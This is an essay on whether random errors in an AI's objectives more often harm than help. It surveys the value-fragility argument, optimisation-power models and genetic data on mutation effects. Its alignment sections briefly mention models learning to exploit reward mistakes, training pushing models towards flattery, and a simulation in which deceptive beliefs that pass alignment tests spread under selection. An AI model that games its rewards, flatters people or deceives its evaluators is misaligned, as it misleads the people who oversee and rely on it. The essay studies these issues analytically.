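# Are random changes to an AI's objectives more likely to harm than to help?

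## The claim and what its words mean

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers, or humanity at large, would endorse. One of the field's best-known arguments is that human value is fragile, meaning that if a powerful system strongly optimises a slightly wrong version of human values, the resulting world will lack most of what people care about. Behind this argument is a more general idea, that blindly changing an objective will more often make the results worse than better. An objective here is whatever developers train a system towards or whatever the system itself acts to bring about. Genetics seems to offer a precedent, since random mutations harm organisms far more often than they help them. Whether the precedent applies to AI depends a good deal on what "random", "slightly" and "harm" mean.

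True utility measures how good each outcome is by the standard that the designers or humanity would endorse. A perturbation is a change to an objective, a reward or a network's internal numbers, and it is random if its direction does not depend on whether it helps. Δ is the difference that a perturbation makes to true utility. The asymmetry claim can be about frequency, meaning that Δ is negative more often than positive (P(Δ < 0) > P(Δ > 0)), or about expected value, meaning that Δ is negative on average (E[Δ] < 0).

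The share of changes that do harm does not determine whether the average change is harmful. Suppose that 90 changes in 100 lose one unit of value each and the other ten gain 20 units each. Most changes harm, yet the average change gains 1.1 units. If instead 90 changes gain one unit each and ten lose 100 each, most changes help, but the average change loses 9.1 units. Counts of harmful and helpful mutations are evidence about how often changes harm. A developer about to release a powerful system has more reason to care about the average effect and the worst cases that lower it.

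Much of the writing on fragility shows only that some small changes are disastrous, which is a weaker claim than either reading. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that disastrous near-misses exist under broad conditions, but notes that this doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

### Yudkowsky's thesis

The word "fragile" in this sense comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals.

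The essay supports its claim with thought experiments, each of which removes one component from an otherwise almost complete copy of human values. A mind without boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that didn't care whether its feelings were about something real would enjoy the sense of discovery or of helping a friend while discovering nothing and helping nobody. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might become an unconscious optimiser that makes real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

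A capable mind has to try new things in order to learn, but Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't need anything like human boredom to do so. He says most possible optimisers would explore as much as is efficient, then spend the rest of time exploiting the best option they had found. In his view, humans value novelty as an end in itself because of the particular way they evolved.

Yudkowsky says that more than one possible "single blow" would destroy all value, but that not every one would. The hand-picked deletions in these cases are the right kind of evidence that such blows exist. They are poor evidence of how common such blows are, because nobody drew the deletions at random. A companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, makes a claim about averages: whoever loses any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness loses "most of the expected value of the Future". But that average covers only futures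 that have already lost one of these three especially important components, and the essay doesn't estimate how often a blind change would remove one.

In the passage of *Value is Fragile* closest to the asymmetry claim, Yudkowsky argues that moving away from human morals towards improvement rather than disorder requires a criterion of improvement, which exists only in human brains. This explains why a blind change has no tendency to improve things, but not why it should tend to make them worse. Without a criterion, a change could still help as often as it harms, just as a tossed coin lands heads half the time. A blind change might tend to do harm because it starts from a good place, which leaves more room to get worse than to get better. Another possible reason is scarcity. A world that people would like uses up matter and energy, and most other purposes would be better served by using them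 differently, so a system indifferent to human values will displace what people value.

Later versions of the claim vary in scope. One extends it to any two agents whose values differ slightly, and says that a future one of them optimises intensely will be poor by the other's standards. If so, a slightly misaligned AI has as much reason to dislike a human-run future as humans have to dislike the AI's. Another version supposes that many agents with different values, none quite the same as yours, control the future, and predicts that you will find little in it to like. These versions are easily confused with a separate thesis, that people who start with slightly different psychologies would still disagree after thinking their values through. Fragility could be true and that thesis false if small differences between people disappear on reflection. If both are true, each person should expect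 to find nearly everyone else's ideal future almost worthless, which seems hard to believe.

The general version also doesn't hold for every pair of values. If a machine fills the world with paperclips (the standard example of a worthless goal), someone who only wanted at least one paperclip is fully satisfied. People who care mainly about the absence of suffering also lose little in that world. And an agent that gives even modest weight to what others want may leave them well off while giving up little of what it wants itself.

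The harm from a changed objective also depends on how hard the AI optimises for it. Paperclips are so far from human welfare that an AI pursuing them produces little that people value, even if it optimises weakly. An AI with a slightly warped idea of honesty would ordinarily act much like an honest one. It would have to search hard through unusual options to find cases where the two ideas lead to very different actions.

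### What changes, and worse than what

Fragility is how much the worth of the final outcome changes when something at the start changes. It can't be determined without specifying what is changed and how the world develops afterwards. Two people can agree on every fact about human values and still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one imagines a single all-powerful maximiser and the other imagines many limited systems under continual correction.

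"Slightly" also needs a measure. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research agenda, gives the extreme example of putting a minus sign in front of an entire objective. This is close to a one-bit change, but a system that optimises the result brings about the worst outcome available. The agenda also notes that small changes usually have small effects. The sign flip is a small change to the code, but it is about as large a change as anyone could make when measured by how far the new scores lie from the old ones.

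A random change to a modern AI system's objectives could be a change to any of at least three things. The first is the training target, which is the reward, rating scheme or written specification that developers train a model towards. The second is the goal that the trained system ends up with, which may differ from the target even when the target was right. The third is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system behaves. Alignment researchers have names for part of this division. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) explains that a misspecified objective is a problem of "outer alignment", while a mismatch between a well-specified objective and the behaviour that emerges is a problem of "inner alignment".

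Errors in these three places affect what an AI does in different ways. A mistake in the training target acts through training, which may dilute it, if there are a thousand sound ratings for each bad one, or magnify it, if the model learns to exploit the mistake as an easy source of reward. A changed goal affects the system's choices immediately and leaves its competence unchanged. Noise in the weights may leave the goal unchanged and just make the system worse at everything, in which case the resulting harm has nothing to do with values. An experiment on one of the three is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

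How the world unfolds depends partly on optimisation power, which is how strongly a system concentrates outcomes on those its objective ranks highest. Cross and colleagues use a simple model of this called the Boltzmann optimiser. It starts with the probability p(x) that each outcome x would have if no one optimised anything. It multiplies p(x) by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the objective's score for x and k is the optimisation power, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. At k = 0, the probabilities stay the same. When k is large, nearly all the probability is on the highest-scoring outcomes.

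Harm is also measured against a baseline. The effect of a changed objective could be compared with what the original objective would have produced, what the exactly right objective would have produced, or what would have happened without any optimisation.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a system chooses treatment plans for a clinic. Of the available plans, 30% work and have a true utility of 1. Another 69% are useless and have a true utility of 0. The remaining 1% are also useless but look excellent on paper. The system's objective correctly scores working plans at 1 and plainly useless ones at 0, but it scores the useless plans that look excellent at 1.3. A fully correct objective would score them at 0. Then someone changes the 1.3 to 1.1. Boltzmann's formula gives the following values for expected true utility.

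| Optimisation power k | No optimisation | Objective before the change (1.3) | Objective after the change (1.1) | Exactly right objective (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

At k = 50, the changed objective serves the clinic better than the old one but worse than switching the system off and picking plans at random. At k = 5, the same flawed objective is far better than no system. It does worse than the exactly right objective in both rows. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a case of the same kind, in which a system that maximises one of two valuable features raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25 when about 6.6 was attainable.

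The choice of baseline also determines whether the asymmetry claim could be false. If changes are compared with the exactly right objective, perfectly optimised, none can help, because no outcome is better than the best attainable one. "Changes harm more often than they help" is then true by definition, provided at least one change makes a difference. The claim could be false only if the baseline is the previous objective or no optimisation. Geneticists compare a mutant with its unmutated parent, which corresponds to the previous objective. Yudkowsky's thesis compares a future with what it might have contained, which is much closer to the exactly right objective. An argument from mutation data to Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore changes baselines.

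### The argument from mutations

That argument seems to have no canonical statement, though its parts appear separately. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* never mentions mutations, although it would be natural to credit the argument to him. The essay treats evolution as the blind process that gave humans their values, not as a model of how an AI's objective might go wrong.

The general principle is older than the AI debate. In *River Out of Eden* (1995), Richard Dawkins wrote that there are many more ways to make a complicated working mechanism, such as a radio, worse than to make it better. He added that a mutation usually has several effects, and that it is unlikely that more than one of them will be good. The economics blogger DBx (2018) reproduces the passage and applies the principle to human society. A post on the forum LessWrong, *changes to an optimised thing make it worse*, extends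 it to anything that has been optimised. In the post's parable, the owner of a watch "repairs" an oddly shaped disk and a stray spring, then learns that each was compensating for something. The post lists human biology and systems of government among its applications, but not the objectives of AI systems.

The debate over cultural drift does compare changes in values to mutations, though it concerns the values of cultures rather than AIs. The economist Robin Hanson worries that modern societies change their norms faster than selection can filter them. A commenter in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* paraphrases this as cultures accumulating mutations and losing function when selection is weak.

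Researchers who do apply evolutionary theory to AI tend to map its terms differently. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) treats a model's beliefs as its genome and has random mutations replace one belief with another. A model's fitness is its score on an alignment test, which Eicher distinguishes from the true value of its beliefs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise distinguishes a program's reproductive fitness from its utility to humans, and the two may be only loosely related.

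Assembled from these parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Long selection has brought the genomes of living organisms close to the best that their circumstances allow.
2. Mutations arise without regard to whether they help.
3. Among the mutations that affect fitness, far more lower it than raise it.
4. An AI's objective stands to true utility as a genome stands to fitness, and an error in the objective corresponds to a mutation.
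5. Therefore, among the errors that affect true utility, far more lower it than raise it.

The conclusion is only that random changes to an AI's objectives are more likely to harm than to help. The premises don't imply that the typical error is large, so even a sound version of this argument would fall well short of establishing value fragility, the claim that a slight error destroys most of the value. That claim needs a further reason to think the losses are large. The best candidate is strong optimisation, which has no obvious counterpart in a mutating genome.

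Nearly all the weight rests on the fourth premise, the mapping, which is plausible only if four conditions hold.

The claim holds only if the starting point is near an optimum. The LessWrong post compares this to standing on a hill, where every step from the summit leads down, and so do most steps from a point half a step away. In a space of many dimensions, a random step from near the summit reliably produces a medium loss, instead of sometimes a big loss and sometimes a small win. Genomes have undergone a very long period of selection, but a rating scheme that a company drafted recently has not, so it may be far from an optimum. From halfway up the hill, small random steps should lead up nearly as often as down.

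The comparison with mutation also requires a changed objective to affect outcomes roughly as a changed genome affects fitness. A harmful mutation typically damages a part, so the organism functions less well, whereas an altered objective leaves the system's abilities intact and directs them at a different goal. That could be much worse, since a competent system would be effective at pursuing the wrong goal. It could also be milder, if the new goal is close to the old one and the system doesn't optimise very hard for it. In the clinic example, the same flaw lowers true utility by 0.05 or 0.83, relative to the exactly right objective, depending only on optimisation power.

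The errors also have to be random. Mutations are random with respect to fitness, but mistakes in an objective have causes that may bias them towards harm or away from it. Raters who prefer flattering answers, for example, push every model that learns from them towards flattery. But Cross and colleagues cite evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, and note that the disastrous objective in one of their proofs is not particularly natural. They expect the most natural approximations to be well aligned when the training guarantee is strong. Systematic errors might therefore be more or less harmful than random ones, and we cannot tell which from mutation counts.

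Lastly, the claim assumes that nothing filters the errors before they take effect. Biologists who want to know the effects of mutation alone try to observe it before selection has removed much of the damage. *counting arguments and ai*, an essay about whether one can predict an AI's goals by counting the possible ones, makes the same distinction: mutation adds noise, and each round of survival and reproduction removes some of it. Developers also filter errors through testing, monitoring and retraining. But what a filter removes depends on what it measures, as Eicher's simulation illustrates by separating fitness from true value. In runs without mutation, a cluster of beliefs that tested well but did harm made up a tenth of the starting pool. After selection on test scores, about 32% of beliefs in the population were deceptive in this sense.

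## What measurements of mutations show

A mutation is a change in an organism's genetic material, which is DNA in all cells and RNA in some viruses. The simplest kind swaps one chemical "letter" for another. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each group of three letters in the gene that encodes it specifies one amino acid. Most amino acids can be specified by more than one group, so some swaps don't change the protein. Geneticists call those mutations synonymous. A nonsynonymous mutation puts a different amino acid into the chain, and a nonsense mutation ends the chain early.

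Fitness is reproductive success relative to a competitor, usually the unmutated parent type. Geneticists set the parent's fitness at 1 and write the mutant's as w = 1 + s, where s is the selection coefficient. A lethal mutation has s = −1. With s = −0.01, mutants leave 99 offspring for every 100 that the parent type leaves, and the difference compounds. If the two types start equally common, there are about 37 mutants for every 100 of the parent type after 100 generations, and about four for every 100,000 after 1,000 generations.

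The distribution of fitness effects gives the share of new mutations at each value of s. This distribution is hard to measure because selection starts removing harmful mutations as soon as they appear, and the worst ones leave no carriers to examine.

### How geneticists measure the effects

The oldest approach, mutation accumulation, tries to remove the effect of natural selection. Researchers split a population into many lines and repeatedly restart each line from a single individual or breeding pair. They choose these at random, so a mildly harmful mutation is about as likely to persist as a neutral one. Then they compare the lines with their ancestor. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes how fitness declined in fruit flies, bacteria and yeast, and researchers inferred that most new mutations are harmful, with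 widely varying effects.

However, a line's decline is the combined effect of many mutations, so this method shows the distribution of their effects only roughly. It also misses lethal mutations, because a line can't be continued from a dead individual. Sequencing lets researchers check that selection was weak. *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate* pooled 4,600 mutations from yeast lines and found that the ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous changes was about what mutation alone would produce.

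Competition experiments measure the effect of each mutation separately. In deep mutational scanning, researchers build a library of thousands of variants of a gene, grow the cells carrying them together in one culture, and sequence samples at intervals. A variant's selection coefficient is roughly the change per generation in the natural logarithm of the ratio of mutant to parent cells. This method covers one gene or a few, in one laboratory medium, for a short time, and it can't detect effects smaller than the measurement noise.

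Favorable laboratory conditions can hide larger effects too. In *Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift*, Rockah-Shmuel, Tóth-Petróczy and Tawfik (2015) cite the example of Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. Parts of Hsp90 that hardly vary in nature tolerated a range of substitutions in the laboratory, but the same substitutions were harmful when cells made less of the protein.

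A third approach infers the distribution from variation in natural populations. In *Estimating the Fitness Effects of New Mutations in the Wild Yeast* (2015), Koufopanou, Lomas and colleagues compared one chromosome across 12 European strains of a wild yeast, using related populations to identify the new variants. New variants were about a third as frequent at sites where every change alters the protein as at sites where no change does, and this shortfall measures what selection had removed.

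This method covers natural environments and long periods, but its results depend on a model. Koufopanou and colleagues had to treat synonymous changes as free of selection, although they had found signs of some selection against such changes. They also had to assume that harmful effects follow a particular family of curves and that each site evolves independently of its neighbours. With small samples, the method can't easily separate how many mutations are beneficial from how beneficial they are.

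### The shares

One of the most complete counts comes from dengue virus. In *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps*, Dolan, Taguwa and colleagues (2021) grew the virus in human and mosquito cells, transferring it to fresh cells nine times. Their sequencing method makes less than one error per million letters, so they could detect very rare variants and follow almost all of the 32,166 possible single-letter changes to the genome. Copying errors recreate each variant at a steady rate, so a lethal variant stays as rare as that rate implies, while a beneficial one accumulates. Between 8% and 12% of variants were lethal, 25–28% were significantly harmful and 0.5–1.5% were significantly beneficial. The rest were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

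Rockah-Shmuel and colleagues studied one bacterial enzyme that protects DNA from being cut at certain sites. They randomly mutated its gene, put the copies into bacteria on small rings of DNA, then exposed the rings to an enzyme that cuts at those sites. Rings survived only if their copy of the gene produced a working protective enzyme. The team repeated this cycle of mutation and selection 17 times. Fitness here means how well a gene variant survives the cutting, not how well the bacterium reproduces.

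| Study | Mutations counted | Harmful | No clear effect | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolan and colleagues | Dengue virus, all single-letter changes | 33–40% | about 60–65% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Rockah-Shmuel and colleagues | Bacterial enzyme, nonsynonymous | 63–70% | 28–35% | 2–3% |
| Rockah-Shmuel and colleagues | Same enzyme, synonymous | 0–4% | 93–98% | 1–3% |
| Rockah-Shmuel and colleagues | Same enzyme, nonsense | 97–98% | 2–3% | 0% |
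| Koufopanou and colleagues | Wild yeast, nonsynonymous | about 80% | about 20% | none detected |

The common summary that most mutations are harmful fits the nonsynonymous mutations in the enzyme and the wild yeast, but not the dengue virus, where most changes had no detectable effect. In all three, harmful variants far outnumber beneficial ones, by at least 22 to one in the virus and about 25 to one in the enzyme. For fruit flies, Koufopanou and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–2% of new nonsynonymous mutations are beneficial.

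These shares count each possible variant once, but some copying errors are much more common than others. Dolan and colleagues weight the variants by how often they arise, and estimate that each time a dengue genome replicates, it has a 40–50% chance of picking up a harmful mutation, more than 100 times its 0.2–0.3% chance of picking up a beneficial one.

The dengue data also offer evidence about the average effect of mutations, which depends on the size of the effects as well as the number of harmful and beneficial mutations. If 8% of variants are lethal, they alone lower average fitness by 0.08, relative to a parent fitness of 1. To offset that, beneficial variants at 1.5% would need an average fitness above 6. According to the team's reconstruction, the populations' mean fitness fell below the parent's in the early transfers because the many harmful mutations outweighed the rare beneficial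 ones. It rose above the parent's only after four or five transfers, once selection had made the beneficial variants common.

### What "neutral" means

The share of mutations counted as harmful in the bacterial enzyme depends heavily on the fitness cutoff. Even synonymous variants had somewhat scattered fitness values, so Rockah-Shmuel and colleagues called a variant harmful only if its fitness was 0.6 or less, well below the usual range for synonymous ones. By that standard, about 67% of nonsynonymous mutations were harmful. Variants with fitness between 0.6 and 0.8 were evidently harmful too, though they looked nearly neutral at first. They fell from about 22% of the mutations in the pool after three rounds to about 7% after 17. Counting them brings the harmful share to about 83%.

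Even 83% may be too low, because the experiment started from a version of the enzyme with four substitutions that probably made it more stable and so more tolerant of damage. Most earlier laboratory scans of other proteins had found that the majority of mutations do little. Rockah-Shmuel and colleagues attribute the difference to their longer experiment, in which mutations accumulated. A protein with stability to spare can tolerate one flaw, but is less able to tolerate the same flaw when it already has several others.

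Population geneticists use "neutral" in another sense, for mutations whose spread or loss depends on chance rather than selection. Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, from the late 1960s, holds that most molecular differences between species, and most variation within them, come from mutations that made no difference to fitness and spread by chance. Most new mutations could still be harmful, because harmful mutations usually disappear quickly and so contribute little to the differences that biologists later find between species.

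Kimura's best-known result is that a population acquires lasting neutral changes at a rate that doesn't depend on its size. If a population contains N copies of a gene, and each copy acquires neutral mutations at a rate of μ per generation, then Nμ neutral mutations arise each generation. With no selection, each has a 1/N chance of eventually spreading to the whole population, so lasting neutral changes accumulate at a rate of Nμ × 1/N = μ. Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) point out that the theory works well for mutations that are neutral in every environment and alongside every other gene variant. Many mutations are only conditionally neutral, meaning that a later change elsewhere in the genome can make them matter.

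Ohta (2015) recalls developing the nearly neutral theory in 1973. It deals with mutations that have small but real effects. Whether selection can act on them depends on the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would play as large a part as it does in the real one. *Evolutionary Population Genetics* (2021) explains that chance outweighs selection when the size of a mutation's effect on fitness, s, is much smaller than 1/Ne, whether the mutation is helpful or harmful. For example, a mutation with s = −0.0001 does the same harm to its carriers in a species with an effective population of 1,000 as in one with 10 million, but its fate is mostly luck in the first, while selection almost always removes it in the second.

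This makes the shares of harmful and neutral mutations hard to compare across methods. In the wild yeast, Koufopanou and colleagues called a mutation effectively neutral if the size of its harmful effect multiplied by the effective population size (Ne) was below 1, and strongly harmful if the product was above 100. About 32% of nonsynonymous mutations were strongly harmful by this definition. With an effective population of 10 million, a mutation would count as strongly harmful if it reduced fitness by more than 0.001%. A laboratory test that can detect only differences of 1% or more would class some mutations nearly a thousand times worse than that as neutral.

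### Are synonymous mutations harmful?

Shen, Song and colleagues (2022) compared synonymous mutations, which biologists have long treated as the standard example of neutral change, with nonsynonymous ones. They built 8,341 yeast mutants, each with one mutation in one of 21 genes, and compared their growth with that of unmutated yeast in a rich medium. About three-quarters of the synonymous mutations reduced fitness, and only 1.3% were significantly beneficial, the latter figure as reported by the science news site Labroots (2022). The distribution of effects looked much like that of nonsynonymous mutations.

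The result also matters for measurements of other mutations, because researchers use synonymous mutations as a baseline. Rockah-Shmuel and colleagues based their cut-offs on the scatter of synonymous variants, and Koufopanou and colleagues used synonymous sites as their sample of sites not under selection. If most synonymous mutations are harmful, studies like these understate the harm done by other mutations.

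According to ASBMB's *Not so silent after all*, an article from a biochemists' society, two papers in 2018 had found that similar fractions of synonymous and nonsynonymous variants in natural yeast strains affected growth. But natural variants have already been through selection, so Zhang's team built new mutants. The team chose genes that affect growth without being essential to survival, cut a stretch of about 150 letters out of each, and filled the gap with versions that differed by a single letter.

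Kruglyak, Beyer and colleagues argue in *Insufficient evidence for non-neutrality of synonymous mutations* (2023) that this procedure could make harmless mutations look harmful. Editing yeast can cause unintended mutations elsewhere in the genome, and cutting out part of a gene can lead to more. The proper control would be yeast that had gone through the same two rounds of editing and received the original sequence back. Shen and colleagues instead compared all their mutants with a single unmutated strain, which came from editing one of the 21 genes. Researchers would be unlikely to choose a sickly colony as that control, but the measurement for each mutant was an average over many colonies, including sickly ones.

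Kruglyak and colleagues also object to how Shen and colleagues confirmed their results. Shen's team rebuilt some mutants and measured their growth separately, but the ones they chose had a median fitness of 0.951 in the original competition, compared with 0.988 for all variants. The large effects appeared again, but among rebuilt strains that had scored at least 0.981 in the competition, median growth was 0.997, barely different from normal. The critics argue that the experiment can't distinguish a 1–3% loss from differences between strains, and many of the reported losses were about that size. They don't claim to have proved the original distribution wrong.

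Zhang's team has maintained that, after accounting for several complicating factors, its estimates don't conflict with other evidence, including how common synonymous variants are in nature. Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Synonymous mutations in essential genes infrequently produce fitness effects* found such effects to be rare in human cell lines but confirmed a few. One of these mutations probably disrupts the way cells cut and join RNA before making the protein. *Protein language models reveal evolutionary constraints on synonymous codon choice*, which tested thousands of synonymous mutations in yeast, notes that selection can act over very long periods on effects too weak to detect in a short laboratory test. Li and colleagues conclude that the question needs more data.

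Kruglyak and colleagues have the stronger argument about this experiment, because it lacked the controls needed to distinguish a small loss of fitness from an artefact of editing. Whether many synonymous mutations are slightly harmful remains an open question. If they are, a large number of mutations would move from "no clear effect" to "slightly harmful", but the number of beneficial ones would hardly change.

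### Are beneficial mutations commoner than they look?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised a different problem for neutral theory in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*. They reanalysed competition experiments and estimated that about 1% of nonsynonymous mutations are beneficial. That share is small, but a beneficial mutation is far more likely than a neutral one to spread through a whole population. The standard approximation for its chance of spreading is 2s, where s is its fitness advantage, compared with 1/N for a neutral mutation in a population of size N. If s is 0.01 and N is 10 million, the group's long-term figure for yeast, the chance is 1 in 50 for a beneficial mutation and 1 in 10 million for a neutral one.

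At those odds, beneficial mutations would make up about 99% of the changes that become permanent, and nonsynonymous changes would accumulate thousands of times faster than neutral ones. In real genomes, nonsynonymous changes generally accumulate more slowly than synonymous ones. Song and colleagues suggest that most of the beneficial mutations are beneficial only temporarily. When the environment changes, a mutation that was spreading becomes harmful and declines before it reaches the whole population, an effect called antagonistic pleiotropy. On this account, populations keep adapting without ever becoming fully adapted to their environment, and over long periods the changes that last are mostly neutral.

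To test the idea, the group let yeast evolve for about 800 generations, either in one medium or in a series of ten. A smaller fraction of the mutations found in the changing environments were beneficial. Only five of the ten separate comparisons were statistically significant, but the combined analysis supported the prediction. The commentary *Deep mutational scans clarify the record of evolution* (2025) accepts that the simulations and the yeast experiments reconcile the laboratory results with the long-term pattern.

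In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer noted that most measured benefits are tiny, so a slightly stricter threshold could reclassify many of them as neutral. The group tried stricter thresholds, then also assumed that beneficial mutations were ten times rarer than measured, and still got far more permanent changes than neutral theory allows. The same reviewer pointed out that the genes studied were all nonessential, which excludes many lethal mutations. The group replied that fewer than 20% of genes in yeast and *E. coli* are essential, too few to alter the conclusion. Another objection, that laboratory media are artificial, is harder to answer, although it fits the group's own view that a benefit in one medium is weak evidence of a benefit in another.

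Evidence from *E. coli* gives the proposed explanation less support. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, tested 80 single mutations from mutation-accumulation lines on different carbon sources. Only 11% of the mutations, and about 4% of the beneficial ones, had opposite effects in different environments. If that were typical, changing environments would cancel too few benefits to resolve the puzzle. Song and colleagues, however, found signs of this antagonistic pleiotropy in yeast in at least nine of their ten changing environments. An important difference is that the *E. coli* mutations arose under weak selection, while the yeast mutations had spread under strong selection.

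If Song and colleagues are right, neutral theory may well need revision, but the shares of new mutations that help or harm would stay about the same. A beneficial share of one percent is close to the figures for dengue and fruit flies. The disagreement is over what happens to the rare beneficial mutations after they arise.

### Fitness depends on the surroundings

The dengue experiment also shows the influence of the environment. Virus populations that adapted to human cells grew worse in mosquito cells, and vice versa. Two mutations that each stop a sugar from attaching to the virus's outer protein helped in mosquito cells but not in human ones. Most beneficial mutations were specific to one host, whereas the lethal and harmful ones overlapped considerably between hosts. A mutation that breaks a protein the virus needs in every host is harmful in all of them, while a beneficial mutation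 usually helps only in particular conditions.

*The loci of environmental adaptation in a model eukaryote* found that beneficial mutations in yeast were more frequent and had larger effects in more stressful environments. *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* found that as *E. coli* adapted over 50,000 generations, strongly beneficial mutations became rarer, while the share of harmful mutations hardly changed.

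A mutant's competitors are also part of its environment. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) grew strains of *E. coli* carrying well-known beneficial mutations in competition with their ancestor and each other. In about 80% of pairings, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and it usually shrank as the strain spread. One reason is that a fast-growing strain uses up the sugar sooner when it is in the majority, which leaves less time for its advantage to build up. In at least two pairings, the advantage became a disadvantage.

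The third premise of the argument from mutations, that far more mutations lower fitness than raise it, is therefore well supported for organisms tested in conditions to which they are already well adapted. It holds among mutations with measurable effects, which in dengue are fewer than half of all mutations. Few beneficial mutations can be relied on to stay beneficial when conditions change.

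## Why most mutations harm: distance from the optimum, size of the change, number of traits

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a geometric model that explains why random mutations harm organisms more often than they help. According to Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, Fisher described it in a page or less, and few biologists used it until the 1990s. In the model, the chance that a mutation helps depends on how far the organism is from its best possible form, how large the change is, and how many traits the organism has. An AI's objective has rough equivalents of all three, so the model also suggests when random changes to it should usually do harm.

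### Fisher's geometric model

In the model, an organism has n independent traits, each with one best value. The organism is a point in n-dimensional space, and the optimum, where every trait has its best value, is another point a distance d away. Fitness falls as d grows, at the same rate in every direction. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up nearer the optimum.

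With two traits, the organism and the optimum can be drawn as points on a plane. A mutation helps if it lands inside the circle that is centered on the optimum and passes through the organism. For a very small mutation, nearly half of all directions lead inside, because the edge of the circle is almost straight over such a short distance. That fraction falls as mutations get larger and the edge curves away, and a mutation larger than the circle's diameter, 2d, always lands outside.

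The exact condition follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Let u be the part of the step that points straight at the optimum. The rest of the step is sideways and has a squared length of r² − u². The new squared distance is then

(d − u)² + (r² − u²) = d² − 2du + r².

This is less than d² only if u > r²/(2d). Dividing both sides by r gives u/r > r/(2d), so the share of the step that points at the optimum must exceed r/(2d). *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) derives the same condition with probability instead of geometry.

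The number of traits matters because it determines how large u/r is likely to be. In 100 dimensions, a random step typically has only about a tenth of its length along any given line. Nearly all of the movement is sideways, and sideways movement always leads away from the optimum. More generally, u/r follows roughly a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, at least when n is above about 10. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore about

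1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n/(2d),

and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Traits (n) | Distance (d) | Step (r) | x | Mutations that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 16% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 25 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 400 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 2% |

A step of 0.6 is well short of 2d, where improvement becomes impossible, yet it helps only about once in 1,000 tries. A step of 0.2 helps 16% of the time from a distance of 1 and 46% of the time from a distance of 10. The share of steps that help never exceeds half, because x can't be negative. At the optimum, d is zero and every change harms by definition.

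The last two rows of the table hold the total length of the step fixed while the number of traits changes. Hwang, Park and Krug (2017), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, explain that this is close to Fisher's original version, but that data seem to support it less than an alternative in which a mutation shifts each trait by a typical amount, σ, however many traits there are. In that alternative, r = σ√n and x = σn/(2d), so extra traits lengthen the step as well as making a step of a given length less likely to help. With σ = 0.02 and d = 1, 16% of mutations help an organism with 100 traits, but only about three in 100,000 help one with 400.

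### How often changes help and what they do on average

A random step is as likely to point towards the optimum as away from it, so u averages zero, and the expected squared distance after a mutation is d² + r². The increase of r² is the same wherever the organism starts. So if the loss is proportional to squared distance (a quadratic loss), the average mutation is harmful at every distance from the optimum, even where nearly half of mutations help.

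With 100 traits and a step of 0.2, as before, a typical mutation at d = 10 raises or lowers the squared distance by about 0.4. These gains and losses almost cancel, leaving an average increase of 0.04. At d = 1, the average increase is still 0.04, but the step's direction typically adds or subtracts only 0.04. That is usually too little to offset the average increase, so most mutations harm. Tenaillon gives the equivalent result for the logarithm of fitness when fitness is exp(−d²/2). The average effect is negative and the same at every distance, while the variance grows with distance.

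Quadratic loss is a special case of a general rule. Let U be any smooth measure of how good a position is. For a small step of length r, equally likely to go in any direction,

average change in U ≈ (r²/2n) × ∇²U.

The last term, the Laplacian, is the sum of the curvatures (second derivatives) of U along the n axes. Slopes cancel in the average because each step uphill is matched by an equally likely step downhill, but curvature doesn't cancel. If U bends downwards, as a hilltop does, a step one way loses more than the opposite step gains.

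At a smooth peak, U can't curve upwards in any direction, so small random changes do harm on average or, if the peak is flat enough, make no difference at this level of approximation. Away from a peak, the average effect depends on how U curves, not on its height or steepness. If the slope is constant, small random changes have no effect on average. Under diminishing returns, where each further improvement is worth less than the one before, they do harm on average, however far away the optimum is.

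The average effect can also be positive. For fitness itself, W = exp(−d²/2), rather than its logarithm, the Laplacian is (d² − n)W, which is positive when d > √n. An organism with 100 traits at a distance of 20 gains about 6% in fitness from the average mutation with r = 0.2, although only 48% of mutations help. Fitness this far from the optimum is close to zero and cannot fall much, so the gains are larger than the losses.

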